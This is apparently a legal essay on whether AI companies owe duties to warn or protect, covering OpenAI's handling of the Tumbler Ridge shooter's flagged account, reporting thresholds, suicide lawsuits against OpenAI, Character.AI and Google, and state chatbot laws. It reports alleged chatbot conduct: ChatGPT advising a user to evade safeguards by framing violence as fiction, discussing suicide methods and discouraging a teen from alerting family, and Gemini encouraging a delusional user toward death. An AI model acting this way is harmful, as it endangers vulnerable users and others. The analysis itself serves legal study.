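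Judge Corley may never reach that question. OpenAI has also argued that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in British Columbia, where the attack took place and the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If she agrees, a Canadian court would probably decide the case under Canadian negligence law, and California's courts would need another case to decide the question.

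## When a company knows enough to act: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

If a court decides that an AI company can owe strangers a duty to protect, it must then decide how much the company has to know before it is required to act. A person has actual knowledge of a fact if she is aware of it. She has constructive knowledge if she is unaware of it but would have known had she taken reasonable care, and the law then treats her as if she knew. A landlord who reads a tenant's letter about a broken stair has actual knowledge that the stair is broken, while one who leaves the letter unopened for a month has constructive knowledge.

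Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person, given what the defendant knew or should have known, would have expected that kind of harm. In California, how foreseeable the harm must have been also depends on what the plaintiff says the defendant should have done. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman raped by an intruder at work argued that the shopping center should have hired guards. The Supreme Court of California held that such an expensive precaution requires a high degree of foreseeability, which plaintiffs can rarely show without earlier similar crimes on the premises. By the same reasoning, a duty to call the police about one user should require less foreseeability than a duty to read everyone's messages.

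### What a flag, a review and a recommendation can prove

The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn at work, but it probably does not extend this rule to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law on acting through others, treats a computer program as a tool rather than an agent. So a reply from ChatGPT to a threat does not by itself show that OpenAI knew about the threat.

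An automated flag is poor evidence that a user is dangerous, because a classifier may flag song lyrics or an essay on *Macbeth*. But it does show that the company could have checked the conversation, which helps a plaintiff prove constructive knowledge if nobody did. A flag could easily go unread. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read. A court would have to decide how many reviewers a reasonable company would employ and how quickly they should get to a serious flag.

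Once an employee reads the conversation, the company has actual knowledge of what the user wrote. It may still not know that he is dangerous, since the reviewer may have thought the messages were fiction. The plaintiff would then have to show that a reasonable reviewer would have seen the danger.

An internal recommendation to call the police is the strongest of these facts, because it suggests that someone at the company saw the danger. But it may only mean that an employee thought a doubtful case deserved a report. A company that encourages staff to raise doubtful cases will get many recommendations that managers reasonably reject. If courts treated every rejected recommendation as proof that the company knew of the danger, managers could protect themselves by approving every recommendation or by discouraging staff from writing them down.

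### What OpenAI admits about Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact them. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

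Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. According to IT之家, OpenAI says in its motion to dismiss that she complained about a new version of ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 and that her use then fell by more than 90%. If so, the company had less recent activity to assess in the last months before the attack.

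On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two members of her family at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. Police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), one of the first reports of the ban.

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary's account comes from her February 26 letter to them, in which she also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria and would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered that account today.

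In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Altman repeated the company's earlier acknowledgment that it had not told the police, but he did not concede that the law required a report.

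OpenAI therefore had actual knowledge of at least some of what Van Rootselaar wrote. The dispute is over whether anyone there concluded that she was dangerous.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families and survivors filed seven suits in April and 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). The suits allege that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They also allege that the safety team recommended giving the chats to the police and that company leaders vetoed this, putting OpenAI's reputation ahead of public safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) adds that, according to the suits, Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision.

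Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. His statement leaves open whether the team made a recommendation that someone else rejected. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees debated whether to call the police and that the company decided against it. That account is consistent with either a veto or an ordinary disagreement that ended in a decision.

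British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. The province also alleges that leaders rejected a recommendation to refer the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but its complaint names Altman among them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The province wants damages for costs such as a new school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could affect far more users than damages would, since it might dictate when OpenAI escalates.

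No court has tested any of these allegations. If the plaintiffs prove that the safety team thought Van Rootselaar was dangerous, they can base their claim on actual knowledge, and even the narrow version of *Tarasoff* that Justice Mosk preferred would cover it. If the staff merely disagreed, the plaintiffs would probably have to argue that a competent reviewer would have recognized the danger. That is a harder argument, because such reviewers have no established professional standard.

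Either way, the plaintiffs must also show that a report would have made a difference. The province claims in its complaint that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). That may be true, but the call would have come eight months before the attack, and the court would need evidence of what the police could lawfully have done in response. Under California's *Thompson* rule, the plaintiffs might also need a threat against a readily identifiable victim, and OpenAI did not mention one in its admissions.

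### The old threshold and the new one

OpenAI's old threshold was "credible and imminent planning". The reviewers had to see a plan, believe it, and think that the user would carry it out soon. (Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes the phrase as "credible or imminent planning", which would have been much looser, but O'Leary's letter says "and".)

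Under the revised threshold, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss them, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

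The change extends coverage to people who seem close to violence but have not described a plan. Suppose a man writes for weeks that his coworkers deserve to die, then says that he has bought a rifle and given away his dog. He has not said whom he will shoot or when. A reviewer could have found no planning to report under the old wording, but she can now infer the risk from the rest of what he wrote. The new threshold should still exclude anger she does not find credible and danger she thinks is remote.

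However, O'Leary's statement about the June 2025 account suggests that "imminent" may not exclude much. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. If OpenAI would now report those messages, either it counts a danger several months away as imminent, or its reviewers would expect violence much sooner than it came. O'Leary also already knew about the attack when she wrote the letter. Reviewers who read similar messages from a thousand strangers will not know which of them, if any, will attack.

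She wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would put the work before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, the Tumbler Ridge suits cannot have caused them, although the other lawsuits and bad publicity OpenAI already faced could have. The date may also matter in court, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove earlier negligence. An improvement made before the injury would not normally get that protection, and the plaintiffs could ask why OpenAI did not go back to the accounts it had recently banned for violence.

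Eby objects that OpenAI chose both thresholds itself. He wants a national minimum standard for reporting that every company must follow. Global News notes that Canadian privacy law does not require private companies to report troubling behavior to the police.

### How many users OpenAI reports

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 such referrals between July and September. O'Leary describes ChatGPT as having hundreds of millions of users, so the rate is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer, over three months. A rate this low makes it unlikely that OpenAI reports every angry user. However, the figure covers only the most severe step, not how often ChatGPT refuses to talk or gives out a hotline number.

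OpenAI did not say how many of its referrals concerned a specific victim or led to an arrest, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of referrals involved a real threat, or tell whether the revised threshold has increased reporting. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these numbers. Other AI companies do not appear to have published comparable figures.

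OpenAI said its referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could change how his messages read, for example if ChatGPT had just proposed a story or asked a leading question.

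OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. These requests are easy to confuse with referrals, but in these cases the authorities contacted OpenAI. There were 10 such requests in the previous six months, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of them.

The company also made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, but does not require them to search for it. A legislature could write a duty to report threats in the same way. But reviewers would have a much harder job with threats, because they would have to predict whether someone will commit a crime, whereas an illegal image is already evidence of one.

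### Whether the cases belong in British Columbia

American courts can dismiss a suit if a foreign court is available and much better placed to hear it. OpenAI argues that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are all in British Columbia, beyond a California court's power to compel testimony, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). OpenAI also argues in its motions that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel reports. It may therefore also argue, as a defense on the merits, that other institutions had a better chance to stop the attack.

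Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general when it sued, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account. It's also awkward for OpenAI to rely on the province's interest in hearing the case at home when the province chose to sue in California. But under *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), American courts give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's, so the motion is serious.

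OpenAI has also asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order that the company produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### The unsealing order and the Stored Communications Act

Judge Corley's order of December 3 decided only whether the public could read the chat logs in the court file. She held that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons to outweigh the usual public access, and that a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already reported many of the conversations. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal them. The Canadian Press reports that she set their release for December 8, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs should help outsiders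 judge whether a careful reviewer would have called the police in June 2025.

OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act. According to IT之家, Corley found that the company had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that it was unable to consent to the disclosure itself. Consent matters because the Act allows disclosure if one party to a message agrees to it. An email provider merely carries messages between other people, whereas someone who types to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI, which would make the company a party to the message.

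If the Act does apply, its emergency exception lets a provider disclose messages to a government agency when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider can turn out to be wrong, as long as its belief was honest. But the exception only permits disclosure, like the state rules that let therapists warn without requiring it. It also fits an attack planned for tonight much better than a worrying account with no date for an attack.

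The Act defines a government agency as an American one, so the exception does not cover sending messages directly to the RCMP. A company can go through the FBI, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case. The exception also does not cover telling the threatened person what the user wrote. A therapist can sometimes call the intended victim without involving the police, but if the Act covers chatbots, a company that wanted to share the user's words would generally have to go to the authorities, which is more drastic for the user.

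### The Florida State University suit

The plaintiff in the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, by contrast, OpenAI admits that people reviewed the account and considered a referral.

The Florida plaintiff could respond that OpenAI had constructive knowledge, meaning it should have known of the gunman's plans because his messages were on its servers and it could have examined them. She could also base her claim on what ChatGPT told him. OpenAI's knowledge of his plans would then matter less, but she would still have to show that the replies helped cause the attack.

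If courts required actual knowledge, OpenAI would be in a better position in Florida than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff looked at the account. Counting constructive knowledge as well would remove this advantage of not knowing, but it would push companies to search more conversations and hire enough people to read the results.

### Three users

A novelist might ask ChatGPT for help with a chapter in which a teenager plans a school shooting, and the system might flag it. A reviewer who opened the conversation would find characters, an invented town and a request to fix the dialogue. OpenAI would then have actual knowledge of a violent text but no good reason to expect violence, so it should close the case. A reviewer who saw only the most alarming paragraph might decide otherwise, so reviewers should be able to read the rest.

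Dangerous users can also claim to be writing fiction. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The reviewer should look for details that the story doesn't need. The novelist's claim to be writing a novel is much less reassuring if he asks how the doors lock at his daughter's real school.

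An angry former partner can be a much clearer case. In 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her with flowers outside her gym and shooting her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. According to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), the system flagged the chats, human reviewers read them, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest on May 29.

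He had given a target, a means and a deadline, so his chats should have met even the old threshold. The police also had the harassing messages the woman had kept, which detectives compared with the chats. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he owned guns, but that his lawyer later said he owned none. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but OpenAI's report to the police was justified because he was already stalking her and the threat was specific.

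Most angry former partners write something vaguer. If a man says only that he hopes his former partner suffers, OpenAI knows little more than that he is bitter. ChatGPT could ask him what happened. If he then says he drives past her house every night with a gun in the car, the revised threshold would allow a report even though he has not given a date.

Finally, suppose a user writes that he is going to shoot up a particular high school but gives no date. Under the old threshold, a reviewer could have decided that the planning was not imminent. Under the new one, the missing date is not enough to decide the case, so she has to look at everything else. If the user is a student at that school who has asked about his father's gun safe and written a farewell note, the threat should probably lead to a call that day. It probably should not if he made the remark once, after failing a chemistry test,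 and spent the rest of the evening on his homework.

A California court might hesitate to find a duty to warn in either case, since it would have to treat everyone at the school as a readily identifiable victim. Washington's rule requires only that the victims were foreseeable, and it would fairly easily cover the student with the farewell note. It could also cover the boy with the chemistry test if he attacked and a jury later decided that the reviewer should have taken him seriously.

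## Duties toward users at risk of suicide

A user who talks about suicide is the company's own customer, so the user's family can argue that the company owed the user care directly, as a doctor does to a patient. Tatiana Tarasoff had never dealt with the therapists, so her parents had to explain why the therapists owed her a duty. The family of a suicidal user avoids that problem, which is the hardest part of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' case.

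When the person at risk is the user, he doesn't need to be warned of the danger. A company can have its chatbot talk to him and direct him to help, or it can tell someone who might reach him. Telling someone else is harder to justify than in *Tarasoff*, because no one else's safety is at stake. OpenAI made this distinction in August 2025, when it said it might report threats against others to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

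There are also far more of these users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. By comparison, OpenAI referred about 200 users to the police in one quarter of 2026.

### What a psychiatrist owes a suicidal patient

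The leading case on therapists is the California Court of Appeal's *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978). Tammy Bellah's psychiatrist, Daniel Greenson, had written in his notes that she was disposed to suicide. She died of an overdose in April 1973, while her parents were spending the academic year in New Jersey. They argued that Greenson should have acted to prevent her death, and that *Tarasoff* required him to tell them what she had disclosed.

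The court rejected the argument from *Tarasoff*, which it read as requiring therapists to keep a patient's confidences unless disclosure would avert danger to *others*. It thought that a duty to reveal suicidal thoughts "could well inhibit psychiatric treatment". But it accepted that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take preventive steps that meet the standards of good practice. Which steps those are is a question for trial, with expert witnesses. (The Bellahs lost anyway, because they had sued too late.)

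Under *Bellah*, Greenson had a duty to treat his patient with care but no duty to tell her parents. An AI company can't treat anyone, so if a court applied *Bellah* to one, the duty would mostly concern whether the chatbot explains suicide methods, encourages the user to attempt suicide, or directs him to people who can help.

### Counselors who are not therapists

The company may not owe even that much. In the Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of Kenneth Nally sued a large Protestant church whose pastors had counseled him. While in the hospital after an overdose in March 1979, Nally told two of the pastors he was sorry he had survived. The pastors assumed the hospital staff knew his state of mind, and they told nobody. Five physicians and a psychiatrist examined him over the following weeks, often because the pastors had arranged or encouraged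 the visit. Two doctors recommended a psychiatric hospital, but his parents refused to have him committed. He killed himself on April 1.

A lower court had held that counselors who are not therapists, whether religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to professionals. The state's Supreme Court reversed. It had previously imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals and psychiatrists with a patient in their care, and it held that knowing someone might kill himself does not create such a duty. It also worried that a duty to refer could stifle counseling, and that people who most needed help might avoid it for fear that what they said would get them committed. Two justices wrote separately that the pastors owed Nally a limited duty, but they saw no evidence that the pastors had breached it.

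A general-purpose chatbot closely resembles a counselor who is not a therapist, so *Nally* is probably the best precedent AI companies have in these cases. But it has weaknesses. The court stressed that the pastors' help was voluntary and noncommercial, and it did not want judges setting standards for religious advice, while ChatGPT is a commercial, secular product. Showing a hotline number also costs a company almost nothing and does not require anyone to be committed.

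Other states may be less protective. In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a university must take reasonable steps to protect a student if it actually knows that the student has recently attempted suicide or has stated a plan or intention to do so. Knowing only that the student has suicidal thoughts is not enough. The university can satisfy the duty by starting its own prevention protocol, or by calling the student's emergency contact if the student refuses help. MIT won because it did not know of any recent attempt, or any stated plan or intention, by the student who died.

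A judge who wanted a cautious rule for AI companies could borrow this one. It might still cover many users, since OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### Encouraging suicide and failing to escalate

Families suing AI companies usually claim both that the chatbot encouraged the user to kill himself or helped him plan it, and that the company could see the danger and did nothing.

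Only the claim that the company failed to act resembles *Tarasoff*. A claim that its chatbot encouraged suicide needs no special relationship, because it concerns harm that the company's own product helped to cause. If a chatbot encouraged a boy to kill himself, the company should stop it from encouraging suicide, and a jury can award damages without deciding whether the company should have called his mother. If the company's only fault was silence, the jury must decide whether it should have escalated.

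Causation is an obstacle both for claims that a chatbot encouraged a suicide and for claims that it failed to alert someone or refer the user to help. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own decision, which breaks the causal link between the defendant's negligence and the death. California recognized an exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) for a defendant who negligently causes a mental condition that leads to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. That exception fits claims of encouragement better than claims of inaction. A family suing over inaction must show that an alert or referral would probably have prevented the death.

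### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida. He had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to her complaint, the conversations became highly sexual. When he said he wanted a painless death, the chatbot allegedly replied, "that's not a reason not to go through with it", a line quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Garcia also said no pop-up had ever directed him to a crisis line. Character.AI announced such a pop-up around the time she sued.

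Garcia's main theories were product liability and negligence, and Character.AI's First Amendment defense did not get them dismissed. Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from her lawyers, presents the central issue as whether the model is a defective product that causes foreseeable harm to young people.

Judge Conway found a plausible duty of care because the defendants had released a product that created a foreseeable risk. Florida law generally imposes a duty on anyone who creates such a risk, so she did not need to compare Character.AI to a therapist. Her ruling helps plaintiffs who say a chatbot caused harm, but it does not establish a duty to alert parents or the police. The January 2026 settlement ended the case without a trial.

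### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it. He died on April 11, 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by his family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him in detail and offered to draft his suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. If that is accurate, the chatbot did considerably worse than fail to escalate, because it discouraged the escalation most likely to save him.

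The parents also allege that OpenAI had plenty of warning. Its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, according to Tech Policy Press. They say that OpenAI was able to stop dangerous conversations or send them to human reviewers, and that it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Yet they allege that ChatGPT never ended a conversation with Adam, notified his parents or directed him to human help, according to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

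These flags all came from one account over a few months, and Adam had also uploaded photos of his injuries. A reviewer who opened the account would have had little reason to think he was writing a story or doing homework. The risk of false alarms is therefore a poor reason to ignore a user like this.

In their complaint, the parents also object to how OpenAI told ChatGPT to handle suicide and self-harm. In 2022 the chatbot refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, according to the parents, OpenAI told it instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

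The parents argue that the old refusal protected users and that OpenAI removed it to keep them engaged. They want a court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide or self-harm methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025). These measures would affect far more than chatbots that encourage suicide. A user who asks about methods may be in great danger, and ending the conversation would leave him to face that danger alone. OpenAI could have told ChatGPT to continue the conversation while preventing it from giving technical advice. A court can therefore condemn the advice without deciding that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation.

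The seven counts are mainly product liability and negligence claims, with others for wrongful death and unfair competition. None is a *Tarasoff* claim, although the parents' complaint that nobody alerted them raises a similar question.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said he had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also invoked Section 230 and its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide and require minors to have parental consent, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and objected that it blamed Adam for breaking the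 terms, PC Gamer reported.

The argument from the terms of use is unattractive because a company can easily foresee that a suicidal teenager will not obey them. The referrals are a better defense. If OpenAI's count is right, the allegation that ChatGPT never directed Adam to help is wrong. But a jury might not give the company much credit for a hundred referrals if ChatGPT was also helping him plan his suicide. The full transcripts, which OpenAI filed under seal, should show how the referrals related to the advice.

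A California judge's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated *Raine* with similar suits from across the state. By December 1, 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would defeat the strict product liability claims but leave the negligence claims.

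In one of the newest suits, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, explicitly alleges a failure to escalate. He says that Mathias asked ChatGPT in March 2026 whether he should kill himself, and that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. To alert them, OpenAI would have had to identify and locate Mathias, then reach the right authorities in Lebanon. The father also alleges that ChatGPT later helped Mathias schedule social media posts to appear after his death. OpenAI could have blocked that help without contacting anyone.

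### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself in October 2025 after two months of increasingly delusional conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google the following March. He alleges that Gemini played the part of Jonathan's "AI wife" and sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. When Jonathan later said he was afraid to die, Gemini allegedly told him that death would let them be together, according to CBS News.

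The complaint alleges that Google's system put 38 "sensitive query" markers on the account between August and early October (IBTimes UK), roughly one a day over the five weeks in question. Nobody allegedly reviewed the conversations as a result, according to Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide*. Lior notes that Google never restricted the account, even after Jonathan uploaded pictures of knives and a video of himself crying.

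If Google flags only signs of self-harm or an attack, rather than any mention of violence, then 38 flags on one account should have led somebody to review the account. The complaint's description suggests that the flags are that narrow, but Google has not had to explain the system in court.

The father is suing for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Google has said publicly that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times (Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). The company had not filed an answer by April 2026, and the federal court in California had scheduled a conference for June 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. No ruling on Google's liability appears to have followed.

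*Gavalas* involved danger to both the user and others. According to the complaint, Jonathan went to the airport armed and waited for a truck that never came. If it had come and he had killed the driver, the driver's family might have brought a claim similar to *Tarasoff*. They would still have struggled to meet California's requirement of a readily identifiable victim, since even Jonathan did not know who would be driving.

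Lior thinks cases like this one could support a duty to protect users from themselves, and she suggests that even adults might name an emergency contact. Restricting the account after 38 flags seems a modest request. A duty to alert someone would be more surprising, because under *Bellah* even a psychiatrist has no duty to disclose a patient's suicidal thoughts. An emergency contact avoids some of this difficulty, because the user has chosen that person and agreed in advance that the company may call.

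### What state laws already require

States can use ordinary consumer law against AI companies. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The examples of harm include failing to discourage suicide. But a company can respond to a claim about false promises either by making its chatbot safer or by promising less.

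Several states have also written laws specifically for chatbots. The main ones require some response to suicidal users, and they differ in whether a hotline notice satisfies them:

| Law | Required response | Who can enforce it | Is a hotline notice enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Keep a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service | Anyone the violation injures, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No. The company must also try to prevent harmful content |
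| New York, AI companion law (in force since November 2025) | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and refer the user to a crisis service | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Probably, if the company makes reasonable efforts to detect the danger |
| Washington, HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Identify signs of self-harm, refer the user to crisis resources, and take reasonable measures against content that encourages or explains self-harm | The attorney general and injured consumers | No, for the same reason as in California |
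| Oregon, SB 1546 (from January 2027) | Detect suicidal thoughts, refer the user to help, and prevent replies that encourage suicide | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | No |
| Idaho and Nebraska, Conversational AI Safety Acts (from July 2027) | Adopt a protocol with reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to a crisis service | The attorney general | Probably |

SB 243 covers companies that offer a "companion chatbot", which it defines as an AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and some video game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, because people use it for companionship as well as work.

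New York's definition of an AI companion is narrower. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product falls outside the definition because it doesn't ask unprompted emotional questions.

New York requires no regular report. California requires a company to publish its protocol and, from July 2027, to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it made. The company must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it does not have to report how many referrals went to people who were not at risk, or whether anyone called the hotline. From the total alone, officials cannot tell whether a company makes referrals carefully or its chatbot shows the hotline to everyone who mentions death.

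SB 243's trigger is also broad. A company must show the notice when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the law doesn't distinguish a passing thought from a plan to act that night. A cautious lawyer might advise showing it to a woman who writes about her brother's suicide, even if she says nothing about her own safety.

EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit that may test how broadly the California law applies. Emma, 13, began using Gemini on a school laptop when it appeared in her Google search results. The suit, filed on November 4, alleges that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. Google could argue that a search feature is not a companion, while her lawyers can point to thousands of messages a month.

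Emma survived because monitoring software at her school alerted a counselor who had left nine months earlier but was still receiving its messages. The counselor contacted Emma's parents. Her mother logged into the school account and watched Emma writing a suicide note, and her father reached her in time. The case shows what escalation can achieve, even by accident. Emma's lawyers complain that Google itself never alerted her parents or the school.

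SB 243 probably did not require Google to do so. Like the New York law, it tells companies to refer the user to crisis services and does not expressly require them to have a person read the conversation, call a parent or contact the police. The phrase "including, but not limited to" leaves room to argue that a reasonable protocol needs more, but a court that agreed would be adding a serious step that the legislature did not mention.

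A company that follows SB 243 can still face a suit like the Raines', because the law states that its duties add to those under other laws. Compliance may help persuade a jury that the company was careful.

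## Why liability can favor too much escalation

A company that watches for dangerous users will miss some of them and escalate some harmless ones. The less evidence it requires before escalating, the fewer dangerous users it misses and the more harmless ones it bothers. Liability can change how much evidence the company requires by changing what each kind of mistake costs it.

### The best threshold

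Suppose a reviewer believes that a user is dangerous with probability p. Let M be the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm, counting the harm to everyone and not just to the company. If she does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. If she escalates, it is (1 − p) × F, because she may have troubled someone harmless. She should escalate when doing nothing costs more:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

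If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 20, F = 1), the threshold for escalating is a 1/21 chance of harm, or about 4.8%. Escalation is then justified even for a user who is 95% likely to be harmless. So a sensible policy produces many false alarms, and their number alone doesn't show that a company escalates too much.

Now suppose the company sets the threshold to minimize its own losses. It bears the full loss from a missed case but only a tenth of the loss from a false alarm, because the user bears the rest. Its threshold falls to 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%, so it escalates for anyone with at least a 1 in 200 chance of being dangerous. It over-escalates users whose chance is between 0.5% and 4.8%.

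This depends on the *ratio* of the two costs. A company that bore a tenth of each would return to a 4.8% threshold. One that nobody could sue might bear a tenth of the cost of a false alarm, through annoyed customers, but only a hundredth of the cost of a missed case, through bad publicity. It would wait until a user was 33% likely to be dangerous, which is much too late. Some liability for missed cases can therefore improve the company's decisions, but too much makes them worse.

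The formula also assumes that escalation always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, the best threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Each escalation step also has its own threshold, because F is tiny for giving a hotline number and large for sending armed police. With M still at 20 and a step that always works, a step with F = 0.02 is worth taking once the risk reaches about 0.1%, while a step with F = 5 requires a risk of 20%.

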